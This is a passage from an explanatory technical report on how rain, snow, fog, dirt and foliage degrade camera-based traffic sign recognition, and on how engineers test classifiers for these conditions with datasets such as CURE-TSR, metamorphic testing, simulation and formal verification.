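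Overexposure also destroys information, because a camera can't record values above its maximum. Suppose the face of a sign has a value of 200 at the right exposure and the digits have a value of 30. If the exposure is ten times too long, these values should rise to 2,000 and 300, but the camera records both as 255. At a tenth of the right exposure, it records them as 20 and 3, so the digits can still be distinguished from the face.

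### Rain in the air and on the windscreen

Falling rain affects the picture differently from water on the windscreen or spray from other vehicles. A raindrop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it moves 6.5 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second and appears as a streak. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a drop 2 m from the camera leaves a streak about 2 pixels wide and 65 long, enough to cross a distant sign from top to bottom. At 20 m the streak is only a fifth of a pixel wide, and thousands of them blend into a pale haze much like thin fog. The streaks change position from one frame to the next, so combining several readings of the same sign should help.

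A drop on the windscreen stays in place until the wiper removes it. It acts as a small, badly shaped lens that bends light from other parts of the scene into the camera, and it is far too close to be in focus. A drop 4 mm across, 5 cm in front of a lens with a 3 mm opening, affects an area about 280 pixels wide in the picture. In the middle 40 pixels, all the light has passed through the water. A sign 50 m away is 24 pixels wide and fits inside that central area. Elsewhere in the affected area, some of the light comes through clean glass, so the sign is visible but has less contrast.

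A sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path moves about 180 pixels across the picture as the car approaches from 100 m to 25 m. One drop can therefore interfere with the view of the sign for most of the approach, but block it completely for only a small part. On fast roads, the car may pass the sign before the wiper clears the drop.

Spray from tyres acts like a local fog, and the same formula applies to the few metres of it between the camera and the sign. But a truck's spray is patchy and changes from frame to frame. One half of a sign may keep most of its contrast while the other half almost disappears, so a single correction for the whole image can't fix both. Spray also carries dirt, which stays on the glass when the water dries.

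### Snow, dew and frost

Snowflakes are larger than raindrops and fall more slowly, at around a metre per second, so they appear as pale blobs instead of streaks. A flake 1 cm across and 5 m away covers about 4 pixels. At night, headlights make nearby flakes brighter than the sign. By day, bright snow on the ground makes the sign darker in the image, because the camera sets its exposure for the whole scene. A white sign in front of a snowbank also has little contrast with its surroundings, which probably affects the detector more than the classifier because the detector has to find the sign's outline.

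Snow stuck to a sign hides part of it, as a leaf would, but is harder to recognise as an obstruction because it is the same colour as the sign's face. A patch of snow over the left side of an 8 makes it look like a 3.

Water on the sign itself matters most after dark. Road signs have a retroreflective surface of tiny glass beads or prisms that sends light back towards its source, so the sign looks bright to a driver or camera near the headlights. On sheeting with a smooth front, an even film of rainwater does fairly little harm because light passes through it without changing direction much. Dew forms separate droplets, which scatter the light on its way in and again on its way out. Less light returns to the car, so the white face turns grey while the black digits stay black. Frost has much the same effect. Dew often forms on calm, cloudless nights, when the sign loses heat to the sky and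 becomes colder than the air, so a sign can go dim even when the forecast is clear.

### Dirt on the glass

The larger a piece of dirt is compared with the opening of the lens, the more harm it does. In the raindrop example, a speck of dust half a millimetre across blocks at most 3% of the light from any point in the scene, too little for anyone to notice in the picture. A splash of mud 5 mm across blocks all the light over an area 80 pixels wide, and part of the light over a much larger area.

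A thin film of dust or road salt may have little effect on a cloudy day, but it scatters light from a low sun or oncoming headlights across the whole image. This adds brightness as fog does, and the camera may respond by shortening its exposure. Dirt also lasts longer than weather, because mud outside the area the wiper clears can affect recognition of every sign on the journey.

### CURE-TSR, a test of one condition at a time

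We can tell from the physics which conditions can destroy information, but not how many signs a classifier will misread. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) began the controlled study of that question with *CURE-TSR*. Earlier datasets included some pictures taken in bad conditions, but didn't label the type or strength of each condition, and several conditions usually changed at once.

The researchers started with clear video from Belgian streets and from a virtual city built in a game engine. They used film-effects software to add 12 conditions at five severity levels, then cropped the signs from the frames. The collection has 2,206,106 images of 14 sign types. Each frame exists with and without each effect, so the street, the distance and the sign are the same in both versions.

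They trained seven methods on 7,292 clear images of real signs and tested them on 3,334 images at each level of each condition, 200,040 in all. Six methods combined one of two simple classifiers with greyscale pixels, colour pixels or a count of edge directions. The seventh was a small convolutional network. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Condition | How the researchers produced it | Effect on accuracy |
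|---|---|---|
| Rain | Streaks across the scene and a bluish tint | Steepest loss at level 1 for most methods, smaller steps after that |
| Snow | Flakes and a white glow | All methods end up at a similar accuracy at level 5 |
| Haze | A grey veil centred on the far end of the street, with some blur | Fairly steady, except for the edge-direction methods |
| Dirty lens | Pictures of dusty lenses over the frame | Uneven, because added dirt often misses the sign |
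| Darkening | Lower exposure | A few points at most |
| Overexposure | Higher exposure | At least 27 points at its worst |
| Blur (two kinds) | Smoothing filters | At least 27 points at its worst |
| Shadow | Dark vertical stripes | Slight loss |
| Loss of colour | A black-and-white filter | At least 10 points at its worst for colour and edge methods, almost none for greyscale |
| Video coding error | Parts of the frame out of place | At least 30 points at level 1 and 46 at level 5 |

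The twelfth condition, random noise, caused a fairly even decline in the network and the edge-direction methods. The overall pattern fits the arithmetic above. Temel and colleagues say darkening had so little effect because all seven methods normalised brightness. Blur and overexposure destroyed detail that the methods needed.

Signs in a darkened copy of a well-exposed picture are easier to recognize than signs photographed in real darkness, though. A camera at night gathers less light, so noise makes up more of what it records, and it may lengthen the exposure and blur the sign. The small effect of darkening in this test shows that a classifier can recognize signs at low brightness, which is only one of the difficulties of driving at night.

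Rain produced the most surprising result. The researchers set the rain levels by eye, and level 1 was meant to leave signs as visible to a person as they were without rain. Yet going from clear to level 1 harmed recognition more than any later step for the colour methods, the edge-direction methods and the network. The researchers blame the streaks, which covered the whole scene even at level 1. The bluish tint may also have contributed. The researchers do not list the greyscale methods, which ignore colour, among those with this steep first loss.

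Setting levels by eye also limits comparisons between conditions. Level 5 means a person can hardly see small and distant signs, whether the cause is rain or blur. The level doesn't correspond to a specific rainfall rate or visibility distance, so the results don't show how heavy rain must be before a car's sign recognition fails.

The small effect of shadows in CURE-TSR is consistent with the earlier finding that a well-placed shadow makes networks misread nearly every sign. The stripes in CURE-TSR fell wherever the pattern put them, and nobody searched for the most harmful position, so the result reflects average placement rather than the worst case.

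### What simulator images added

In a second experiment, Temel and colleagues tried three kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered images to the training set. Adding mirror images of clear signs lowered accuracy by 6.78% on average, as might be expected when the set includes both "no left turn" and "no right turn", because a mirror image of one looks much like the other. Adding 3,080 Belgian images with artificially added bad conditions lowered accuracy by only 0.45%.

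Adding the same number of simulator images with bad conditions raised accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of seven methods and 12 conditions, by the paper's count (its table shows 73). The average gain was about 2%. Accuracy rose most for Gaussian blur, the smoother of the two kinds of blur, at 3.97%, followed by lens blur at 3.02% and rain at 2.80%. Average accuracy fell slightly only for coding errors.

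The experiment doesn't show that the classifiers learned to cope with bad weather, because the simulator additions also brought more varied images. They contained 220 different images of each sign type, with new angles and lighting, while the Belgian additions came from 20 photographs of each type that were already in the training set. Darkening and shadow had reduced accuracy little in the first place, yet accuracy rose by 2.12% under darkening and 2.37% under shadow, close to the gains for rain and snow.

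Recognition in haze improved by 2.22% even though the simulator images contained no haze. Temel and colleagues suggest that training on blur and overexposure helped because haze resembles both. But more varied pictures of signs could equally have made the classifiers slightly better in all conditions. A separate trial with clear simulator images would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

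### From cropped signs to video

CURE-TSR tests classifiers on signs that have already been located. The full videos behind it form a second dataset, CURE-TSD, which has 5,733 videos of 300 frames each, made from 98 clear originals, half of them real and half simulated. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes CURE-TSD and the results of a 2017 competition in which competitors had to find each sign in the frame and name its type.

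Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the signs present that it finds. The winning team, Neurons, reached 55% precision and 32% recall over the whole test, so it missed about two signs in three. Severe conditions lowered the four best teams' precision by an average of 17 percentage points and their recall by 28. All four systems also did worse as the signs got smaller.

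In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) looked more closely at the two best systems on the real Belgian videos. On clear video, the first had a recall of 0.29 and the second 0.07. The table shows how far each system's recall fell, as a percentage of its clear-video value, and how far its average precision fell.

| Condition | Fall in recall, first system | Fall in recall, second system | Fall in average precision |
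|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100% | 35% | 55% |
| Haze | 100% | 2% | 11% |
| Snow | 87% | 14% | 11% |
| Dirty lens | 87% | 8% | 28% |
| Overexposure | 98% | 66% | 71% |
| Gaussian blur | 89% | rose 6% | 18% |
| Lens blur | 59% | rose 11% | 12% |
| Darkening | 52% | 0% | 19% |
| Shadow | 21% | 17% | 8% |

Over all 12 conditions, the systems' average precision fell by 29% and their average recall by 68%. In a separate breakdown by severity, they fell by 20% and 65% at level 5. The systems missed many more signs in bad conditions, while the share of false detections grew less, so a driver would more often see no speed limit than a wrong one.

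Averaging obscures a large difference between the two systems. Haze removed practically all of the first system's correct detections and almost none of the second's, although both processed the same frames, so the haze can't have erased the signs that the second system found. The second system found only 7% of the signs even in clear video, presumably the largest and easiest ones, which would be the last to disappear in haze.

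Colour probably explains part of the first system's collapse. It also lost all its correct detections when the researchers removed the colour from the videos, and Temel and colleagues conclude that it relied heavily on colour. The simulated rain tinted the picture blue and the haze covered it in grey, so the change of colour may have harmed this system as much as the streaks and the loss of contrast did. The system failed even though its team had built a stage that identified the condition and tried to correct for it, and both teams could train on videos with the same 12 effects.

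The second system's slight improvement under blur is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that blur removed fine patterns that had caused false detections. Fewer false detections should have raised precision, but precision fell by 17% under both kinds of blur. Recall rose only from 0.07 to 0.08, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Darkening halved the first system's recall, although it had hardly affected recognition of the cropped signs in CURE-TSR. The brightness of a cropped sign is easy to normalise, but a detector has to find the sign in a whole frame, where a bright sky or a lamp can dominate the average brightness and leave the sign too dark even after normalisation.

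The researchers also subtracted each clear frame from its altered version and separated the difference into coarse and fine patterns. They propose using these patterns to predict how well detection will work. Darkening and overexposure produced almost identical patterns, yet average recall fell by 41% under one and 92% under the other. In this case, the patterns showed how the image had changed but not whether the change could be undone.

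### Newer models on drawn weather

The classifiers in CURE-TSR were simple even for 2017, and their accuracy is a poor guide to how well current cars recognize signs. Newer systems score far higher on the same material. In *Traffic Sign Detection Under Adverse Environmental Conditions Based on CNN*, Gao, Hu and Liu (2024) report 95.03% accuracy on part of CURE-TSD, with rain, snow, fog, lens dirt and lens blur at all five severity levels. Their system first identifies the condition, then enhances the parts of the image that contain signs, and finally runs the YOLOv4 detector.

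This method processes 12.79 frames a second, so a car at 72 km/h travels about 1.6 m between frames. The best earlier method was 2.81% more accurate but processed less than one frame a second, so the same car would travel about 26 m between frames. That is longer than the final stretch in which a sign is easiest to read.

The step from a recall of 32% to an accuracy of 95% overstates the progress, because the two figures measure different things on different selections of video. CURE-TSD also has only 98 original scenes, and neighbouring frames are almost the same, so a model trained on part of it may score higher because its training included the same streets and visual effects. Still, the 95% result makes it unlikely that the simulated weather had erased most of the signs that the 2017 systems missed.

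An even simpler way to raise a score is to remove poor-quality images. Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, gave every image in CURE-TSR a quality score and removed those below a threshold from both the training and test sets. A convolutional network then averaged 93.8%, against 77.5% for the best competing method, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of an easier test. In a car, rejecting a poor frame is sensible if a better one follows a moment later. If mud covers the camera, every frame is poor, and rejecting them all leaves the car with no reading.

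*Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026) tests YOLOv8, a widely used detector from 2023, on real clear-day video with simulated rain and snow added. The simulation includes falling particles, motion blur, lens distortion and reduced visibility. Both rain and snow made detection markedly less accurate. Snow caused additional problems by covering parts of signs, lowering contrast and changing how signs reflect light.

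The same study found that recognition declined less for signs with strong contrast and distinctive shapes than for signs with fine details or weak colour contrast. Signs behind leaves show the same pattern, but for a different reason. A leaf may not cover the number, whereas blur affects the whole sign and removes the smallest features first. The simulation combined blur, particles and distortion, so the overall decline doesn't show which of them reduced recognition most.

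Not every test shows a decline. *TS-YOLO* reports a detection score of 98.4% on CCTSDB2021, a collection of Chinese road scenes, and consistent performance in fog, rain and low light. But CCTSDB2021 sorts signs into only three broad groups (prohibitions, warnings and instructions), so a detector can be scored as correct on a blurred speed limit sign by recognising the red ring, without reading the number.

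### Results from real weather

Detectors of general road objects are much less accurate in rain and snow. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares four of these detectors using mean average precision, a score that is lowered by both missed objects and false detections.

| Detector | Loss in rain | Loss in snow |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 29% | 24% |
| YOLO11m | 24% | 24% |
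| Faster R-CNN | 19% | 16% |
| DETR | 35% | 24% |

Fog caused no measurable loss in YOLOv8n and little in the other three models. All four did worst at night, but this may not apply to signs because, unlike most pedestrians and animals, they reflect headlights back to the car. *Traffic Sign Detection and Quality Assessment Using YOLOv8* (2025) reports robust sign detection both day and night.

Mishra and colleagues report their Edge-TSR system's results for signs alone, from video of Indian roads at night. They filmed one drive in rain, one in dense city traffic without rain and one on country roads without street lighting.

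| Measure | City, no rain | Rain | Dark country road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (mean average precision) | 73.1 | 61.2 | 56.6 |
| Share of all signs found and correctly named | 75.3% | 68.6% | 62.1% |
| Precision, averaged over sign types | 75.2% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| Recall, averaged over sign types | 72.1% | 72.7% | 58.4% |

In rain the system's precision dropped by 21 points while its recall hardly changed. Mishra and colleagues attribute the steady recall to the rule that keeps a label once several readings have agreed on it. The rule preserved correct labels when drops on the lens lowered the detector's confidence. The system still gave more wrong labels, and the rule may keep those as well.

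On the dark roads, the detector's performance fell more than the classifier's. The researchers' explanation is that headlights make a sign bright enough to read once the system has found it, but a sign is hard to find against a black background. The signs in that video were also smaller, with about a third of the average area of those in the city video. Sign size can't explain the decline in rain, because signs in the rain and city videos had almost the same average area. But the streets and the mix of signs were different, so the gap of about 7 points in correctly named signs is only a rough estimate of rain's effect.

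The largest set of real-weather results suggests the opposite. Lazar and colleagues counted the signs that Qualcomm's combined camera and laser scanner system missed in more than 2,500 hours of driving.

| Weather | Recorded sequences | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Light rain | 26,898 | 0.38% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 0.34% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Light snow | 4,182 | 0.36% |
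| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |

The system missed about half as many signs in heavy snow as in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues attribute this to slower driving, which gives the system more frames in which to find each sign. The system also missed fewer signs in towns (0.32%) than on highways (1.16%), which fits this explanation, although towns also have more signs and a different background. Fog was the exception, probably because its droplets weaken the camera's picture and reflect the scanner's laser light.

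At night the system missed only 0.17% of signs, compared with 0.67% by day. The researchers warn that the night figure may be too low, because the people who checked the recordings also had trouble seeing distant signs in the dark. A sign that neither the system nor the checker saw doesn't count as missed. The same problem could affect the figures for heavy snow, where checkers may have overlooked snow-covered signs. The table also covers only whether the system found a sign, so a system could find every speed limit sign in a snowstorm and still misread the numbers.

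## How do engineers reproduce these conditions in tests?

Engineers create these conditions themselves because waiting to film enough speed limit signs under fresh snow might take years, and they would rarely get a clear picture of the same sign from the same place for comparison. The cheapest method is to draw rain onto existing photographs, and the most expensive is to drive a real car past a sign with a real branch in front of it. Cheap tests can be repeated exactly millions of times, but they only imitate the weather. Realistic tests include the windscreen, the lens and the car's movement, but a team can afford only a few of them.

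### Drawing up the list of conditions

Engineers can start from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken. ISO (2022) calls a circumstance that sets off such a hazard a "triggering condition" and the technical weakness behind it a "performance insufficiency". In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. For a partly hidden speed limit sign, the triggering condition might be a leaf over the left side of an 8, and the insufficiency a classifier that treats the leaf as blank. Engineers would reproduce the leaf in a test and change the classifier to fix the problem.

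In a hazard analysis, the team starts with a harmful outcome, such as a car showing 80 in a 30 zone, and works backwards to the errors that could produce it and the possible causes of each error. ISO 21448 calls for tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones. The search is the weak point. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the standard's list of factors to consider is not exhaustive. Wan (2025), in a Munich master's thesis titled *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, still found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. If nobody on the team thinks of dew, for example, a classifier can pass every test on the list and still fail on a clear, damp night.

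The operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and light in which a driving system is designed to work, sets the outer limits of the list. To be testable, it needs numbers. BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), from the British standards body, suggested these bands:

| Condition | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Beyond heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, by rate | under 2.5 mm/h | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h | 7.6 to 50 mm/h | violent up to 100 mm/h, then cloudburst |
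| Snow, by visibility | over 1 km | 0.5 to 1 km | under 0.5 km | none |

The document lists vegetation among the fixed structures beside a road, but has no scale for how much of a sign the vegetation covers. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) has since replaced it and gives guidance on an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which has separate headings for rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles and light.

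Weather records show how often each condition occurs, but they often lack the measurements most relevant to sensors. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (Connected Places Catapult, 2021) distinguishes between describing weather by its physical properties, such as drop size, and by its effect, such as visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to what happens in a sensor, but historical records are more likely to contain visibility.

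Averaged rainfall records can misstate the rain a car drove through, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. For example, ten minutes of rain at 60 mm/h in an otherwise dry hour give an hourly average of 10 mm/h. The record then shows heavy rain, even if the car drove through violent rain during those ten minutes.

### Checking answers without labelling every picture

An altered picture is useful only if the tester knows what the classifier should answer. A large test has too many pictures for people to label. Metamorphic testing avoids the labelling by comparing two answers from the same program. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.3 can still check that a program's answer for −0.3 is the negative of its answer for 0.3.

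For a traffic sign, the test has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on a photograph of a sign.
2. Choose a change that leaves the sign's meaning intact, such as moderate rain.
3. Apply the change to a copy of the photograph.
4. Run the same classifier on the copy.
5. Compare the two answers.

Adding rain doesn't turn an 80 into a 30, so the answers should be the same. In symbols, with *f* for the classifier, *i* for the photograph and τ for the change:

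$$f(\tau(i)) = f(i)$$

If a classifier gives different answers for the same sign before and after weather is added to the picture, at least one answer is wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct answer. If the answers match, both could still be wrong, as *MarMot* (2023) notes. For example, a classifier that answered 30 to every picture would pass every rain test. Testers can guard against this by using photographs that already have labels, such as those in GTSRB, or by also making changes that should alter the answer. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic light detectors, adds weather, which should not change the detector's output, and also changes a light's colour or position, which should change the output to match. The equivalent for an 80 speed limit sign would be to replace the 8 with a 3.

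*DeepTest* (2017) applied the method to networks that steer a car. Adding rain to a picture shouldn't change the steering angle much, but the test needs a limit loose enough to avoid false alarms and strict enough to catch faults. *DeepTest* allows deviations about as large as the errors the network already makes on unaltered pictures. Sign recognition needs no such limit because the predicted sign type either changes or doesn't. But the tester still has to decide how much rain to add, because a changed answer isn't a fault if the rain is too heavy for anyone to read the sign.

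Even branches that cover little of a sign can hide the detail that distinguishes it from another. If a leaf covers the left side of the 8 on an 80 sign, so that the number could equally be 30, a test that accepts only 80 gives credit for a lucky guess.

### Drawing rain and dirt on photographs

The simplest tools, such as those used to make CURE-TSR, apply one effect at a time. Jöckel and Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, designed a more careful framework in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (2019). It sorts defects by whether they arise on the sign, in its surroundings or in the camera, and uses probabilities to choose which ones to combine. The framework first picks a time and place when people drive, then weather that fits both, and finally the defects those conditions would produce. Weather archives and road maps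 can supply many of the probabilities, and experts estimate the rest, such as how often signs are dirty.

Choosing defects in realistic proportions gives a better estimate of average performance, but a rare condition such as heavy rain then hardly affects the score. A team that wants to measure performance in heavy rain also needs a test in which heavy rain is the only defect.

Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, explain how they draw seven defects on GTSRB pictures: rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign, and dirt or steam on the lens. For defects such as dirt, they make one layer for the colour and another for the opacity, and blend them with the photograph:

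$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,c$$

Here *x* is a pixel's original brightness, *c* is the brightness of the dirt, and α is its opacity at that pixel, from 0 to 1. Mud with a brightness of 80 and an opacity of 0.6 would change a sign's white face from 200 to 128 and its black digits from 30 to 60, shrinking the gap between them from 170 levels to 68. The earlier formula for fog has the same form, with one opacity for everything at the same distance. Dirt is patchy, so its opacity varies from pixel to pixel. The researchers generate a new irregular pattern for each picture to stop a classifier from learning a fixed one.

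The order in which the software adds defects also matters. Dirt on a sign makes it reflect less light from headlights, and steam on a lens looks darker at night than by day. The software therefore draws defects on the sign first, then those in the surroundings, then those in the camera. Each step passes information to the next. For example, a separate layer records how well each part of the sign still reflects light.

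Labels such as "light rain" need checking before use. The researchers' examples of light, average and heavy rain use rates of 11.1, 21.6 and 33.3 mm/h. All three fall within BSI's heavy band, and the "light" example is more than four times the upper limit of BSI's light band. The Fraunhofer team also had not yet matched its drawings to measured rain. Jöckel and Kläs left open which setting would best represent 4 mm of rainfall, so a rate in mm/h is only an input to the drawing program.

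A later version, in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), adds haze and a second kind of backlight. It applies each of the nine defects at three intensities and expands GTSRB's 39,209 training images to 409,440. Only motion blur and artificial backlight vary as a car approaches a sign, while the other defects stay the same. This is important for testing systems that vote over several frames, because if every frame had a new pattern of dirt, voting could correct errors that real dirt would repeat each time.

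Image tools let testers control a defect exactly, at almost no cost per picture. But the GTSRB pictures are already cropped around the sign, so the test leaves out the detector, as well as camera responses such as a longer exposure in the dark. A pass in a rain test shows only that the classifier can handle that tool's simulated rain on those photographs. The Fraunhofer tool couldn't yet draw objects that partly cover a sign, such as branches, which Jöckel and colleagues list among the remaining difficulties.

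### A robustness test on German signs

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compares two classifiers on pictures altered in many ways. Both had learned the 43 sign types in GTSRB. The larger network, Inception-v3, had earlier training on general photographs and classified 99.0% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The smaller one had a similar design but no earlier training, and it classified 97.4% correctly.

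For each kind of change, the researchers set a bound, the largest change allowed. A picture counts as robust if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the bound. The robustness score is the share of correctly read pictures that are robust. In the researchers' example, a score of 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees means that for each of the other 13.5%, the test found a rotation that caused a wrong label. The score is stricter than ordinary accuracy because one such rotation fails a picture. It also depends on the search, since trying more rotations can only lower it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published the full list of bounds in a 2020 technical report.

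| Change to the picture | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise, rotation, uniform brightness or hue | Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% |
| A limited number of pixels changed by any amount | The smaller classifier failed on more than a third of pictures |
| Every pixel changed slightly, in the most harmful way | About half of pictures robust for the smaller classifier, almost none for the larger |
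| Some parts of the sign brighter and others darker | Both much less robust than to uniform brightness |
| One sticker of varying size, position and angle | Very low scores for both |

The classifier that was more accurate on clean images did far worse when every pixel changed slightly, a weakness that clean accuracy did not reveal. The researchers had trained both classifiers on pictures with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and small colour changes, which they think at least partly explains the good scores for rotation and colour.

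The list of changes includes blur but not rain, snow, fog or branches. Stickers are the closest to occlusion. The scores for them are poor, which fits the earlier evidence that small covers in the wrong place can impair recognition, but these are again worst-case results.

The test also showed that two changes together can cause failures that neither causes alone. The robustness score was 94.7% with the sign shifted within the frame, 93.0% with it rescaled, and 85.5% with both changes allowed. Shifting alone therefore caused failures on 5.3% of pictures and rescaling alone on 7.0%, so at most 12.3% failed under a single change. Both changes together caused failures on 14.5%, so at least 2.2% of pictures failed only under the combination. A team that tests rain and dirt one at a time could miss failures of the same kind.

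Berghoff and colleagues expect carmakers' classifiers to be more robust on average than their own, which they trained with very limited resources. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how well current cars recognise signs. The test method is easier to reuse, since it needs only a classifier, labelled pictures and a list of changes to make to them.

### Proof instead of samples

No matter how many altered pictures a team tests, it may miss a harmful one that falls between two of them. Formal verification addresses this by treating the classifier as a set of equations and either proving that no change within a stated bound alters its answer or finding one that does.

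*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) offers both approaches in one tool, for haze, contrast and blur. Its haze follows the earlier fog formula and is controlled by a single number, ε, which equals 1 minus the transmission. ε is 0 for a clear picture, 1 for solid haze, and 0.53 for a sign 50 m away when the visibility is 200 m. A second number controls contrast, making bright pixels brighter and dark ones darker until they reach the limits of the scale. A third controls blur by setting how widely each pixel mixes with its neighbours.

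The sampling version first tries a haze level of 0.5. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the tool tries 0.75, and if not, 0.25. It halves the interval nine times, until it is narrower than 0.002. The proving version leaves the haze level, ε, unknown and uses a solver to check whether any value between 0 and the bound gives a wrong sign type a score at least as high as the right one. If no such value exists, no haze up to that bound can change the answer for that picture.

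Paterson and colleagues first tested six classifiers on seven German speed limit signs. The two best were convolutional networks, with 98.8% and 98.4% accuracy on unaltered images. The more accurate network did better in light haze, but the other overtook it at a haze level of about 0.7 and also did better under changes of contrast. A carmaker that considered only accuracy on unaltered images could therefore choose the wrong classifier for a foggy region.

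Both convolutional networks classified an image of solid haze as the same speed limit, so their answers for that sign were correct even when haze hid it completely. This made recognition of that sign seem almost unaffected by haze. Breaking the results down by sign type reveals such meaningless correct answers, which an overall average hides.

The researchers ran the proving version only on the two smallest networks, which had clean accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%, and on 30 pictures of one speed limit. In all 30 cases, the proof and the sampling found the same lowest harmful haze level. On one picture, the first network failed at a haze level of 0.451 and the second at 0.225. Under the fog formula, these levels correspond to visibilities of about 250 m and 590 m for a sign 50 m away, a large difference for two networks of similar accuracy.

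Their second test, on small photographs of everyday objects, showed that sampling can miss errors. A network classified a truck as an automobile at a haze level of 0.072, as a truck again at 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. The halving search returned only the error at 0.365. It had found an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, so it never tested levels below 0.25. The solver found the first error because it checked the whole range.

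A proof is therefore stronger than a sample, but it covers only the changes the formula describes, and only in the pictures that were checked. It does not cover patchy fog or sensor noise. Berghoff and colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that the available methods could not handle the large networks used in practice, and that even simple rotations were hard to verify. A guarantee for a network that misreads about a sixth of clear signs mainly demonstrates the method.

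Branches are harder than haze to describe with a bound. Uniform haze can be described by one number, its strength, but describing a single leaf takes at least five: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. Twenty leaves therefore take at least a hundred numbers, and twigs and shadows add more. A bound on how many pixels may change is simpler but far too broad. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, 4% is 41 pixels, and there are more than 10<sup>73</sup> ways to choose them. Nearly all of these are scattered dots that no leaf could produce, so a harmful example found within this bound may have nothing to do with foliage.

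The earlier proofs for rectangular patches avoid this by fixing the patch's shape. Existing tests often change part of a picture in equally simple ways. *Sensitive Region-based Metamorphic Testing Framework using Explainable AI* (2023) cites black dots in random places as the main precedent. DeepCert leaves raindrops that affect part of a lens to future work. If a leaf hides the only strokes that distinguish an 80 from a 30, a proof that the classifier always answers 80 would show that the classifier is bad.

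### Rendered streets and generated weather

In a driving simulator, engineers place a sign, a tree and a car in a virtual street and set the sun and the fog, and the software calculates what the camera would see. As the car approaches, a branch in front of the sign shifts across it as a real one would, unlike a branch pasted onto a photograph. The simulator also has exact information about the scene, so it can calculate the occlusion level in every frame. ISO observes that a complete description of a scene is possible only in simulation.

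Simulated video can test the whole chain from detector to final label. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers feed the video to the computer that will go into the car. This reveals delays that a test on an office computer would miss.

The weakness of simulation is realism, especially in surfaces and lenses. To make the surfaces of their rendered German signs more realistic, Sielemann and colleagues trained a network to generate dirt and wear, then used ordinary rendering to calculate the light on the resulting sign. Dirt learned from examples looks less uniform than dirt generated by a formula, and engineers can still control the lighting and camera through the renderer. Passing a simulator test is good evidence that the software handles the geometry and timing of approaching a sign, but weaker evidence that it handles water on glass, unless someone has compared the simulated drops with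 real ones.

Generative models alter an existing picture instead of building a scene. In 2018, *DeepRoad* used one to change the weather in driving scenes, then checked whether the steering stayed nearly the same. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a newer generator in the same way. One of its tests keeps the lane's direction and angle but changes the weather to snow. Each generated picture must also fit the system's operational design domain, so a system designed for motorways isn't tested on a farm track.

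A generated picture can contain small errors and still work for a steering test if the lane stays in place, but a small error can invalidate a sign test. A digit's stroke may be only 2 pixels wide, and if the generator changes an 80 to a 60 while adding snow, a recognition system that correctly reads 60 is marked wrong. Jöckel and Kläs avoided generative networks in 2019 because the quality of the results seemed unstable. Better generators make such mistakes less often, but a tester still has to check the sign in each picture, or copy the original sign back in and add the snow to it by formula.

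Video models extend the method from single pictures to a car's whole approach to a sign, but they must keep every detail consistent between frames. If a patch of snow jumped around the sign, a system that votes across frames would see parts of the sign that would stay covered on the road. Engineers also have less control over the weather than in a simulator. An instruction such as "heavy snow" doesn't set a visibility in metres, so they would have to measure the contrast in the finished video before comparing it with BSI's bands.

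### Real water, real fog and real branches

A weather chamber is a hall with nozzles that produce rain or fog around a real car or camera. The drops on the windscreen are real, so engineers don't need a formula for how they bend light, and the real fog reflects headlights back into the lens. Engineers can set the density of the fog, measure it, and repeat the test the next day.

The hall's length limits how far the camera can be from the sign, but engineers can partly compensate in fog tests by making the fog denser. Suppose the camera can be at most 25 m from the sign. At that distance, fog with a visibility of 50 m leaves 22% of the contrast, the same as fog with a visibility of 200 m leaves at 100 m. But the sign is 48 pixels wide in the example camera at 25 m, compared with 12 pixels at 100 m, so the engineers would also need a quarter-size model of the sign, 15 cm across.

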